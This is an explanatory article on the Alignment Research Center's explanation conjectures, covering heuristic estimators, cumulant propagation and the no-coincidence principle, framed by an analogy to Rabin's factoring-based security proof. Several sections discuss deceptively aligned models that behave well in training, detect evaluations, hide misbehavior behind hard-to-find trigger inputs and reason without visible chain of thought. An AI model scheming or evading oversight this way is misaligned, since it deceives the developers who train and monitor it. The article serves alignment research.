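# Conjectures that neural network behavior can be explained, and their use as hardness assumptions for AI alignment

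## Hardness assumptions, circuits and the problem of a deceptive model

Explanation conjectures are unproven mathematical claims that even surprising behavior of a computation has a short explanation that an algorithm can use. The main ones come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organization, and concern circuits and neural networks. They belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers would like to prove that a trained model is not deceiving the people who trained it, but nobody knows how to state such a theorem. Cryptographers cannot prove outright that their codes are secure either, but they can often prove that anyone who broke a code could also solve a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers, for which no one has found an efficient method. They call the belief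 that no such method exists a hardness assumption. Alignment has no hardness assumption about a model's motives, and the explanation conjectures are the nearest candidates.

### A security argument in three parts

*Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) proposes a signature scheme that shows how such a proof works. A signer picks two large primes, p and q, publishes their product N and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can square a number modulo N, which means squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N. Someone who knows p and q can also go backward, from the remainder to a number that squares to it modulo N. The signer signs a message by producing such a square root.

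The argument for the scheme's security has three parts. The first defines a break as an efficient algorithm that receives N and the square of a random number, and returns a square root more than a negligible fraction of the time. The second assumes that no efficient algorithm can factor N, a separate problem that involves no signer or messages and that anyone with a computer can try to solve. The third is a reduction, a procedure that turns any break into a way of factoring N.

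Someone with a square-root finder can use it to factor N. They choose a random number y, square it, and give the finder only the square, which has four roots modulo N, ±y and ±w. The original root can't be determined from the square alone, so half of the finder's correct answers are w or −w. If x is such an answer, x² and y² leave the same remainder when divided by N, so N divides (x − y)(x + y), but it divides neither bracket alone. The greatest common divisor of x + y and N is therefore p or q, and Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly. The textbook *Cryptography* gives an example with N = 77, where the roots of 23 are ±10 and ±32. If y was 10 and the finder returns 32, then x + y is 42, and the greatest common divisor of 42 and 77 is 7.

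Katz's *Lecture 8*, from a University of Maryland course, shows that a finder that succeeds with probability ε yields a factoring algorithm that succeeds with probability at least ε/2. Rabin pointed out that even a finder that worked in one case in a thousand would factor N after about 2,000 runs, so if factoring is infeasible, forging even a small share of signatures is infeasible too. Nobody had such a reduction for RSA, the better-known scheme published shortly before his, so breaking RSA might be easier than factoring, though it is no harder.

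A security proof rules out only the kind of break it defines, so that definition matters as much as the reduction. An attacker who can get the signer to return a root of y², for a y the attacker chose, can use the signer in place of the finder in the reduction and recover the secret primes. To prevent this, Rabin had the signer add a random suffix to each message and scramble the result before signing. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest later defined security to cover such attackers. Under their definition, an attacker may collect signatures on messages of its choice, each chosen in light of the earlier ones, and still must not be able to forge a new one.

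No one has proved that factoring is hard. The evidence is that many capable people have tried in public, on numbers that anyone can download, and progress has been slow. It was faster in 2026. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he found in September with Anthropic's model Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still puts 2048-bit numbers out of reach of any non-quantum computer. In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported a further advance against the old 1024-bit keys but none against longer ones. Rumors of a much better factoring method spread later that month, but America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) had found no published algorithm behind them by November 28. Such an algorithm would break both the hardness assumption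 and Rabin's scheme. Anybody could check its answers by multiplication, so the failure would be easy to see, which is why the assumption's survival counts as evidence.

### Circuits, certificates and randomness

ARC states its conjectures about circuits and networks in terms of computational complexity. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates that turns input bits into output bits. Each gate computes a simple function of a few bits, such as AND, OR or NOT. One can convert any program that runs for a bounded time on inputs of fixed length into such a circuit. A neural network with fixed weights, running on a digital computer, is in effect a very large Boolean circuit.

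Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. Trying every possible input to a circuit is not efficient in this sense. A circuit with 300 input bits has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Deciding whether any input makes a circuit with one output bit output 1 is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Here the certificate is an input that makes the circuit output 1, since anyone can run the circuit on it. Deciding whether the circuit outputs 0 on every input is a problem in coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have such certificates. One input that produces a 1 proves that the answer is no, but testing many inputs without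 finding one does not prove that the answer is yes, and nobody knows a general form of short certificate that would. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that no proof system has a short proof for every circuit that always outputs 0.

Safety claims tend to be coNP statements. For example, "This model never helps with a coup" is a claim about every input, so a single transcript can refute it, but no number of harmless transcripts can prove it. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture concerns certificates that are weaker than proofs and that an algorithm may sometimes wrongly accept.

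A problem can be hard in the worst case, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, or hard on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on most instances drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of them is trivial, and the factoring assumption therefore has to specify how the signer generates N. Katz says explicitly that the assumption is that some method exists for generating numbers that are hard to factor. Rabin had a similar worry about other schemes, that a function might be hard to invert in general but easy in one percent of cases, and a forger could search for messages that fell into that one percent.

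The remaining notion is pseudorandomness. An object is pseudorandom if a short random seed determines it but no efficient algorithm can tell it from a truly random object noticeably better than by guessing. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* relies on a conjecture of this type, that random reversible circuits (in which every gate can run backward) look like random shufflings of their inputs once they have enough layers. The conjecture lets a theorist treat such a circuit as truly random and calculate how often a given pattern should turn up by chance. It also suggests that circuits may be hard to explain, because a pseudorandom object has a great deal of structure, all of it in the seed, that efficient tests do not find.

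### A model that behaves well until it matters

Developers train a model by rewarding good behavior on examples, then test it on more examples. Either step can miss rare behavior. A model that does something disastrous once in a billion queries has about a 0.1 percent chance of doing it in a million tests, but will do it about once a day in a service that answers a billion queries daily.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difficulty. Let M be the model, D a distribution over inputs, and C a catastrophe detector, which is a program (perhaps itself built out of AI models) that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developers want to make the average of C(M(x)), over x drawn from D, as small as possible, while an adversary adjusts D to make it large. Training against that average requires a way to estimate it, and the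 obvious way is to draw inputs at random and count the catastrophes. In the paper's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, so the true rate is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing even one case takes about 10¹⁸ samples, or some thirty years at a billion samples a second. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

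A model might also misbehave precisely on the inputs that testers cannot produce, which is a worse problem than misbehavior that is merely rare. For example, a program could behave well unless its input contains a square root, modulo N, of a random square z written into its code. A tester who could reliably find bad inputs for such programs could find square roots modulo N, and therefore factor N by Rabin's reduction. If factoring is hard, no efficient search will find the bad input, although anyone who reads the code will notice the condition. Nobody expects training to produce this exact program, but a capable model could make its behavior depend on evidence that is hard to fake, such as real control over a company's servers, and testers would again be unable to trigger the misbehavior.

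Alignment researchers call a model of this kind deceptively aligned, or scheming. It pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training because it infers that good behavior will get it deployed. Christiano (2026) says in *Returning to ARC* that current systems can already detect when developers are evaluating them. A model whose main goal was wide deployment would look aligned in every evaluation, and training would reinforce whatever made it look that way. Christiano concludes that no form of behavioral training can penalize scheming itself, because a scheming model and an honest one earn the same reward. That conclusion is strongest for a model that never reveals its scheming. Less careful models do get caught, and Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at only 20 to 30 percent.

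Developers can also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) expects this check to weaken and reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Why the claim about motives will not serve

A cryptographic security proof needs a definition of a break and a hard problem that any break would solve. The claim "this model has no deceptive motive" comes with neither. Anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying, but there is no accepted way to compute from a network's weights whether its motives are deceptive. Two researchers who agreed on every number in the network could still disagree about the answer, so someone trying to refute the claim would have no way to show that they had succeeded.

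Replacing motives with outputs gives a precise condition that the detector flags none of the model's outputs on a given set of inputs. This is an ordinary coNP statement, but it differs from the original concern, because a deceptive model can satisfy it by fooling the detector and a well-meaning model can violate it by making one terrible mistake.

A further obstacle is that the claim concerns a single model. For any one number N, however large, some short program prints its factors, so "N is hard to factor" means nothing until someone specifies a family of numbers and a way of sampling from it. A training run likewise produces one set of weights. To turn a claim about those weights into a hardness assumption, we would have to specify what population of models they come from and what fraction of that population an algorithm must classify correctly, which again requires knowing the right answers.

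Rabin's reduction works because anyone can compute the primes p and q from a forger's output. A similar reduction would not work for a deceptive model, because deceiving its developers without detection does not give anyone the solution to a problem that mathematicians care about.

### Explanations in place of motives

ARC proposes dropping the claim about motives and instead making a conjecture about behavior in general. Paul Christiano founded ARC after leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he contributed to the now standard technique of training models on human feedback, according to the OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him to its board in 2026. He returned to run ARC the same year. The evaluation group METR began as an ARC project, but ARC now does mostly theory. Its approach is somewhat like a cryptographer's, in that its researchers reject an alignment algorithm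 as soon as they can tell a plausible story in which it eventually fails, often without running it. They accept that they may overlook methods that would work on realistic models.

ARC wants to explain why a trained network performs well at all, which is surprising because a network with random weights does not. Christiano describes the research plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, a view he traces to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who calls it the no-coincidence principle. The second is that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network was. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds.

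If a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, that belief is part of why it scores well in training. A full explanation of the scores would include the belief, and an algorithm given that explanation could predict what happens when the belief is absent. If no explanation reveals the deception, the model's behavior may be a counterexample to the conjecture, which is a mathematical statement that can be studied without settling what a motive is. It is far from obvious that an explanation of the scores would expose the deception. It is also far from obvious that such a conjecture could serve the purpose that the hardness of factoring serves in cryptography, since a hardness assumption is a claim that no efficient algorithm exists for a certain task, while ARC's conjectures are claims that one does.

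Christiano appeals to experience to support the bet on explanations. Someone might expect a search algorithm to solve 1 percent of a certain kind of puzzle but find that it solves 99 percent. In essentially every such case, he argues, people have eventually understood the result well enough to derive it. The record is impressive, but it comes from phenomena that mathematicians and physicists found by hand, which may be the simple ones. Christiano grants that machine learning looks different so far. Nobody can predict from the weights of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, how often it will solve math problems drawn from a simple distribution; one has to run it and count the successes.

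### Explanations for algorithms, not for people

The word "explanation" suggests something a person can read and understand, and most research on the insides of networks has looked for explanations of this kind. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to break a network down into parts with recognizable meanings, for example by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to pick out patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. Neyman and colleagues describe the aim of nearly all such work as partial, human understanding, whereas they aim for full, algorithmic understanding. An ARC explanation would be a text in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as unreadable, which only an algorithm would use, to estimate something specific such as the rate of catastrophic outputs.

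ARC made this choice for safety reasons, because humans might not be able to understand the structures that matter most. It demands completeness for safety reasons too. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC considers a researcher who reasons that no single neuron can be deceptive and therefore inspects the network one neuron at a time. The researcher would find nothing, because deception lies in how the parts interact. Winer wants a decomposition into simple pieces that cannot coordinate with one another, but he admits that ARC has no exact definition of the kind of analysis that would produce one.

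Two leading interpretability teams have scaled back their ambition to understand networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic a year later, citing the needs of present-day safety work. ARC can take some encouragement from this, since it never expected human-readable parts to add up to a full explanation. But the shift is no evidence that a full explanation exists in some other form, or that an algorithm could find it with a reasonable amount of computation.

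## Estimating by presuming independence

ARC proposes heuristic arguments as a candidate for explanations that only an algorithm needs to read. A heuristic argument gives a best guess at a quantity and leaves the guess open to revision. Mathematicians often reason this way when they cannot find a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether such reasoning could have exact rules, as proof does. They observed that much of it relies on a default they call the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for two quantities and know nothing about how the quantities are related, we treat them as independent and multiply the estimates to estimate their product. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating this default earlier in essentially the same form.

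### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The prime number theorem implies that a random whole number x up to N has a roughly 1/ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000, that is about one number in 14. The theorem does not give the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime, but if we presume that the two events are independent, the chance is roughly 1/ln² N. We should then expect about N/ln² N pairs, which is about 5,239 for N = 1,000,000.

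The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is more than a third too low. We can improve it by looking for connections between the two events. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. 3 divides neither number only when x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which happens 1/3 of the time. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and for any odd prime p it is p(p − 2)/(p − 1)². The product of all these factors, including the 2, is about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 6,917.

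Most of the remaining gap comes from using the density of primes near one million for the whole range, even though smaller numbers are more often prime. Using the density 1/ln x at each x gives an estimate of about 8,248, within 1 percent of the true count. Without the divisibility factors, the estimate would be 6,247.

Christiano and colleagues say such an estimate can fail by chance or because of a connection that nobody has noticed. The simple method predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there happen to be four, which is a failure by chance. For the other kind, suppose we count pairs of primes x and x + 1 instead. The same reasoning again predicts 5,239 pairs below one million, and it predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. That probability accounts for chance but not for an overlooked connection. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only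 such pair is 2 and 3.

Overlooked connections can be much harder to find than that one. Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. If we treat nth powers as randomly scattered, we get a 2.8 percent chance of any solution for n = 4. For n = 3 we expect infinitely many solutions, though only about three with a and b up to a million. But there are no solutions for n = 3. A formula makes larger solutions for cubes from smaller ones, and every large solution would have to arise this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. For a similar equation, the crude method gives a better prediction than Euler's. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ = d⁴ − c⁴ has no solutions. Presuming independence, we would expect infinitely many, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. The smallest solution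 has a = 95,800, b = 217,519, c = 414,560 and d = 422,481.

It is hard to measure how often the method works. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because they were judging their own arguments and had no formal standard to stop them from arguing for whatever they already expected.

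### Passing estimates through a circuit

Number theorists learn from experience which connections to look for, but an algorithm needs rules. Christiano and colleagues proposed looking for these rules in a simple problem, that of estimating how often a circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random.

The simplest method, mean propagation, goes through the gates in order and computes each gate's probability of outputting 1 as though its inputs were independent. Each input bit gets probability 1/2. If the inputs to a gate have probabilities p and q, an AND gate gets pq and an OR gate gets 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). A NOT gate turns p into 1 − p. For the circuit "x AND NOT x", mean propagation gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, although the circuit never outputs 1. The error comes from treating x and NOT x as independent when both depend on the same bit.

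Covariance, which measures how much two quantities tend to rise and fall together, corrects the estimate. For any X and Y, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), where E stands for the average. If we write bits as the numbers 0 and 1, AND is multiplication and NOT x is 1 − x. The covariance of x and 1 − x is −1/4, so the estimate for x AND NOT x becomes 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which is correct.

Covariance propagation applies this idea to a whole circuit. Christiano and colleagues describe it for circuits that add and multiply real numbers, whose inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm keeps a mean for every gate and a covariance for every pair of gates, and updates them as follows:

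- For a gate that computes a + b, the mean is E[a] + E[b], and the covariance with any earlier gate j is Cov(a, j) + Cov(b, j).
- For a gate that computes ab, the mean is E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b), and the covariance with an earlier gate j is E[b]Cov(a, j) + E[a]Cov(b, j).

Similar formulas give the variance of each gate. The rules for addition and for the mean of a product introduce no new error. The rule for the covariance of a product with j is a guess, because that covariance depends on how all three of a, b and j vary together. The algorithm uses the value that would be correct if the three followed a joint normal distribution, which is the bell curve extended to several variables.

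For the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are inputs, the two factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates 0 × 1 = 0. Covariance propagation adds the covariance of the two factors to this. That covariance is the variance of z₂, which is 1, because adding the constant 1 to one factor and the independent input z₁ to the other doesn't change it. The estimate is therefore 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. This is correct, because the product expands to z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², and only z₂² has a nonzero mean, which is 1.

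Covariances do not capture every relationship. Let x and y be random bits and let w be 1 exactly when x and y differ. Any two of these bits are independent, so every covariance is 0 and the estimate for "x AND y AND w" is 1/8. But the three can never all be 1. What the covariances miss is the third cumulant, κ, which is whatever remains of the average of a triple product once the means and covariances have been accounted for:

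E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z)

For the three bits, κ is −1/8, which lowers the estimate to 0. Larger groups of variables have higher cumulants, defined in the same way. The mean is the first cumulant and the covariance is the second.

Cumulant propagation goes through the circuit gate by gate, computing new cumulants from earlier ones and setting every cumulant it is not tracking to zero. The presumption of independence thus becomes a presumption that a group of variables has no joint interaction until someone points one out. Tracking all the covariances among n gates takes on the order of n² steps, and tracking all the larger groups soon takes too much computation. The algorithm therefore takes as advice a list, π, of the groups worth tracking. This list is a concrete, if primitive, example of the kind of explanation ARC is looking for.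 Winer describes cumulant propagation as the general strategy behind one of ARC's best current estimators, for a simple type of neural network.

### What a good estimator would do

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient algorithm G that takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of arguments π, and returns a number G(X | π), its best guess at X given those arguments. G resembles a proof checker, except that it always returns a guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. G does not search for arguments, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments it is given.

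This definition also allows programs they want to exclude, such as one that runs a circuit on random inputs and averages the results. Suppose that X is a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, and that 1,000 of them, chosen at random, all turn out to be 7. A sampler would estimate that the average term is about 7. The kind of estimator they want, which they call deductive, would correct its estimate for only those 1,000 terms until it is given a reason why the others would be similar. They say they cannot define this distinction formally.

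Even a sensible-looking rule can produce nonsense. One could guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Let A and B be bits about which nobody can prove anything. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, but the midpoint rule gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2. To exclude such behavior, Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have:

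- It returns c when asked about a constant c.
- It is linear, so that G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π).
- It respects proofs. If someone has a proof that X is at least 0, they can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments G receives.
- It ignores arguments that have no bearing on X.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- It presumes independence, so that G(XY | π) = G(X | π)G(Y | π) unless π gives some reason to think that X and Y are related.

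They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Cumulant propagation has all of them except respect for proofs, because it can return a negative estimate for the average of a square. For example, let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y have covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. If the advice leaves out the pair X and Z, the algorithm sets their covariance to 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2. Replacing −1.2 with 0 would discard what the algorithm had worked out, and a simple version of that fix would also break linearity. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. But for higher cumulants, they knew of no comparable repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

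*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, presents an estimation algorithm for Boolean circuits that is linear and respects proofs. The algorithm lists the constraints that these two properties place on its estimates, then finds numbers that satisfy them all. But uninformative arguments can change its estimates, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Since the previous method fails on proofs, neither method has all six properties, but the properties may still be compatible. Nobody could yet prove that they conflict, because two of them, the presumption of independence and the rule about irrelevant arguments, have not been stated exactly.

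### Errors that cannot be predicted

The 2024 paper looks for a further property that would narrow the choice of estimator, based on the idea that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If the available arguments suggest that an estimate is too low, the estimate should already be higher.

Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no other information, each digit is estimated at 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the true value of 78. Before G is given the proof for √101, its estimate of its own later estimate should still be 90. More generally, for any set of arguments Π and any subset Π′, G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) should equal G(Y | Π′). Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability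 theory. A stronger condition, error orthogonality, requires that G's estimates of other quantities, based on some or all of the same arguments, also not help predict its error on Y.

Both conditions have problems because they involve G's estimates of its own output. A programmer could make G detect when it is estimating its own output for some Y and return the required number, which would satisfy iterated estimation without improving G's other estimates. The conditions also give little guidance on how G should handle simple inputs, because even the simplest equation they produce includes G's own code.

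Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition that doesn't refer to G's estimates of its own output. They called an estimator accurate if, over a chosen distribution of problems, its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with a chosen set of simpler estimates. This worked badly on both of their test problems. For one of them, estimating the average product of many correlated normal variables, they proved that finding the accurate weighted combination of even two simple estimates can be as hard as counting the inputs that make a circuit output 1, which nobody expects an efficient algorithm to do.

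The other problem was estimating the permanent of a square matrix, which is found by taking every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products. Presuming independence in three different ways gives three quick estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. The accurate combination of the three can be negative even when no entry is. This happens for matrices of odd size, 3 × 3 or larger, that have a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. For matrices without negative entries, the most natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-matrix estimate. It is never negative where it is defined, but it isn't accurate in their sense. The choice of distribution also seemed arbitrary. They concluded that accuracy was inadequate, but had no satisfactory property to replace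 it. They suggested explaining a network through a statistical model of its internal activity instead.

### Valid arguments that mislead

Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by a new fact even if all its arithmetic was right, because some of its steps hold only until someone points out a connection between the quantities involved. For example, the estimate of how many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime fails once someone points out that one number in each pair is even.

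Valid information can also make an estimate worse. In an example from the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues, A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof increases the error from 1 to 2.

This does little harm if the arguments are chosen without bias, but someone may have selected them to favor one conclusion. For example, a sum of a million terms that are each +1 or −1 with no pattern will probably be within 2,000 of zero. An advocate can push the estimate to about 500,000 by correctly computing only the terms that equal +1.

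Letting an opponent reply does not always improve the estimate. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite sum whose terms shrink, with a third weighted +2 and the rest −1. The sum is almost certainly finite, but each argument for a higher value moves the estimate further than each argument for a lower one, so a debate between two advocates drives the estimate to infinity. For another quantity, which provably lies between −1 and 1, new arguments can still push the estimate back and forth between those limits forever.

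This matters for alignment because the advice about a neural network would come from a search. The 2024 paper suggests searching for arguments that lead G to predict that the network performs well in training, perhaps by adjusting them alongside the network. A search that rewards arguments for a favorable estimate can select one-sided ones, like that of the advocate who computes only the positive terms.

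One response is to penalize arguments for their length. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs of a circuit can prove that it always outputs 1, but doesn't explain why all the results are the same. The 2022 paper suggests scoring an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact being explained, minus the explanation's length. A later version, surprise accounting, penalizes each computation in the argument. Christiano and colleagues expect such a penalty to help a search find good arguments, but not to stop cherry-picked ones from misleading G. The 2022 paper replies that this problem seems to be confined to badly behaved quantities, and says that if cherry-picking could prevent convergence for arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

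### Vaintrob's criticism and partial defense

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC on a work trial and left unconvinced by the basic idea. As he saw it, ARC had noticed that simple independence assumptions work well in both statistics and parts of mathematics, and had inferred that a single formal language could combine statistical arguments with logical proof. He thought this didn't follow, just as the fact that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists doesn't imply a general theory that unites their subjects. In his view, the twin prime argument is a useful way to generate conjectures but doesn't indicate that a formalism is missing.

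Vaintrob later withdrew the blanket objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The objection had left out the role of Gowers's no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit has some property far more often than chance would allow, and we want the complete reason. Part of the reason may be statistical. For example, a circuit's outputs may lean toward 1 because its last layer contains more OR gates than AND gates. Part may be logical, as when a circuit always outputs 0 because one component searches for counterexamples to a true theorem. A full account of such circuits would need both kinds of reason, so it makes sense to look for a language that can express them together.

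Winer similarly defends ARC by pointing out that it claims only that when a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated argument would explain the failure. This answers the objection that the presumption of independence is often wrong, but it relies on the more sophisticated argument existing, and the examples from number theory cannot establish that one always exists for circuits.

Vaintrob still has reservations. Whether two parts of a particular circuit are independent is an ordinary mathematical question that has to be settled case by case, and Vaintrob sketched an argument that no system of "logic plus heuristic arguments" could be truly distinct from logic with some extra axioms. Vaintrob also still considers the twin prime example misleading, and would like ARC to work less on universal questions and more on particular systems. Results so far give that advice some support, since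 cumulant propagation is a usable method for a specific class of circuits, while the search for a general estimator has produced mostly obstacles. Vaintrob's most serious doubt comes from cryptography, which could hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone without a secret key. Vaintrob expects heuristic arguments to be of little use against deception hidden in that way.

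## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The no-coincidence principle, which softened Vaintrob's criticism, is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. It comes from *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023), which argues that mathematicians who call an unproved statement "probably true" are relying on this principle to judge whether there is likely to be a reason for the statement.

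One of Gowers's examples is that mathematicians widely believe π is a normal number, meaning that every sequence of digits turns up as often as it would in random digits. Each single digit would make up a tenth of the total, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that the digits of π are all 0s and 1s from some point on. Gowers argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and almost any reason one can imagine would produce a bias that shows up within the first million digits. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits and found no bias.

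Gowers admits that the second step is less secure, because some patterns do mislead. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, and someone who stopped after twelve decimal places would wrongly conclude that it was a whole number. It comes so close because it equals a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny. That pattern stops after twelve digits, whereas a bias in π would have to begin after trillions of digits without one, and it is much harder to think of a reason for that.

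The principle differs from ordinary induction. If 11 percent of the first million digits of π were 3s, induction would predict that the excess continues. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might not apply to later digits.

### Chebyshev's bias after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Alignment Research Center gives Chebyshev's bias as an example of an apparently outrageous coincidence that turned out to be true. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The ratio of the two counts tends to 1 as more primes are included, but in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes with remainder 3 seem to stay more numerous. Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* counts 619 primes with remainder 3 up to 10,000 and 609 with remainder 1. Primes with remainder 1 first outnumber the others at 26,861. They lose the lead at the next prime, 26,863,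 and do not regain it until 616,841. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that they regain it infinitely often.

The squares of primes cause the bias. Bernhard Riemann's method for counting primes estimates the number of primes up to x plus half the number of squares of primes up to x, plus some smaller terms. We should expect this total, rather than the primes alone, to split evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1, so all the squares of odd primes count toward that side, and the primes with remainder 1 should lag by about half the number of odd primes up to √x. For x = 10,000, this predicts a gap of 12, and the actual gap is 10.

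ARC's statement that the only proof of the bias depended on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis is no longer entirely true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) for Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists use these functions to count primes by remainder. GRH places their important zeros on a single line, which limits how far the counts can differ from an even split. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof passed every check in the proof-checking language Lean.

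In his own version of the claim, Chebyshev gave each odd prime p the weight e^(−xp), positive for remainder 1 and negative for remainder 3, and conjectured that the sum falls without limit as x approaches 0. Platt and Trudgian (2018), in *Fujii's development on Chebyshev's conjecture*, note that this is equivalent to GRH for the L-function that separates the two remainders. Another version gives each prime the weight 1/√p. For this version, Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, derived from GRH that the share of x for which remainder 3 leads tends to 100 percent. Sheth's *Euler Products at the Centre and Applications to Chebyshev's Bias* (2024) reached much the same result independently.

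The best-known figure for the bias dates from 1994, when Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that remainder 3 leads about 99.59 percent of the time in the plain, unweighted count. They measured time on a logarithmic scale because the share has no limit on an ordinary scale, as Jerzy Kaczorowski had shown assuming GRH. Their calculation assumes GRH and also that the heights of the zeros are linearly independent, which roughly means that no exact whole-number relation connects them. The November proof does not cover the second assumption, which is itself a presumption of independence, since the main ground for it is that nobody knows a reason why the heights should be related. So there is now a proof of the bias in its weighted forms, but the 99.59 percent is still a heuristic estimate. Mathematicians knew the reason for the bias in both the weighted and unweighted counts, the squares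 of primes, long before the proof.

### Reasons and efficient proofs

A proof does not always give a satisfying reason why a statement is true. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) imagines that it fails for some number n with a thousand digits. One could prove this by showing, for every prime p below n, that n − p is not prime. The proof would be valid, but far too long for any computer to check. DeDeo therefore proposes a weak no-coincidence principle, under which every apparently outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof. The principle is weaker than Gowers's because a short proof can still fail to explain the coincidence.

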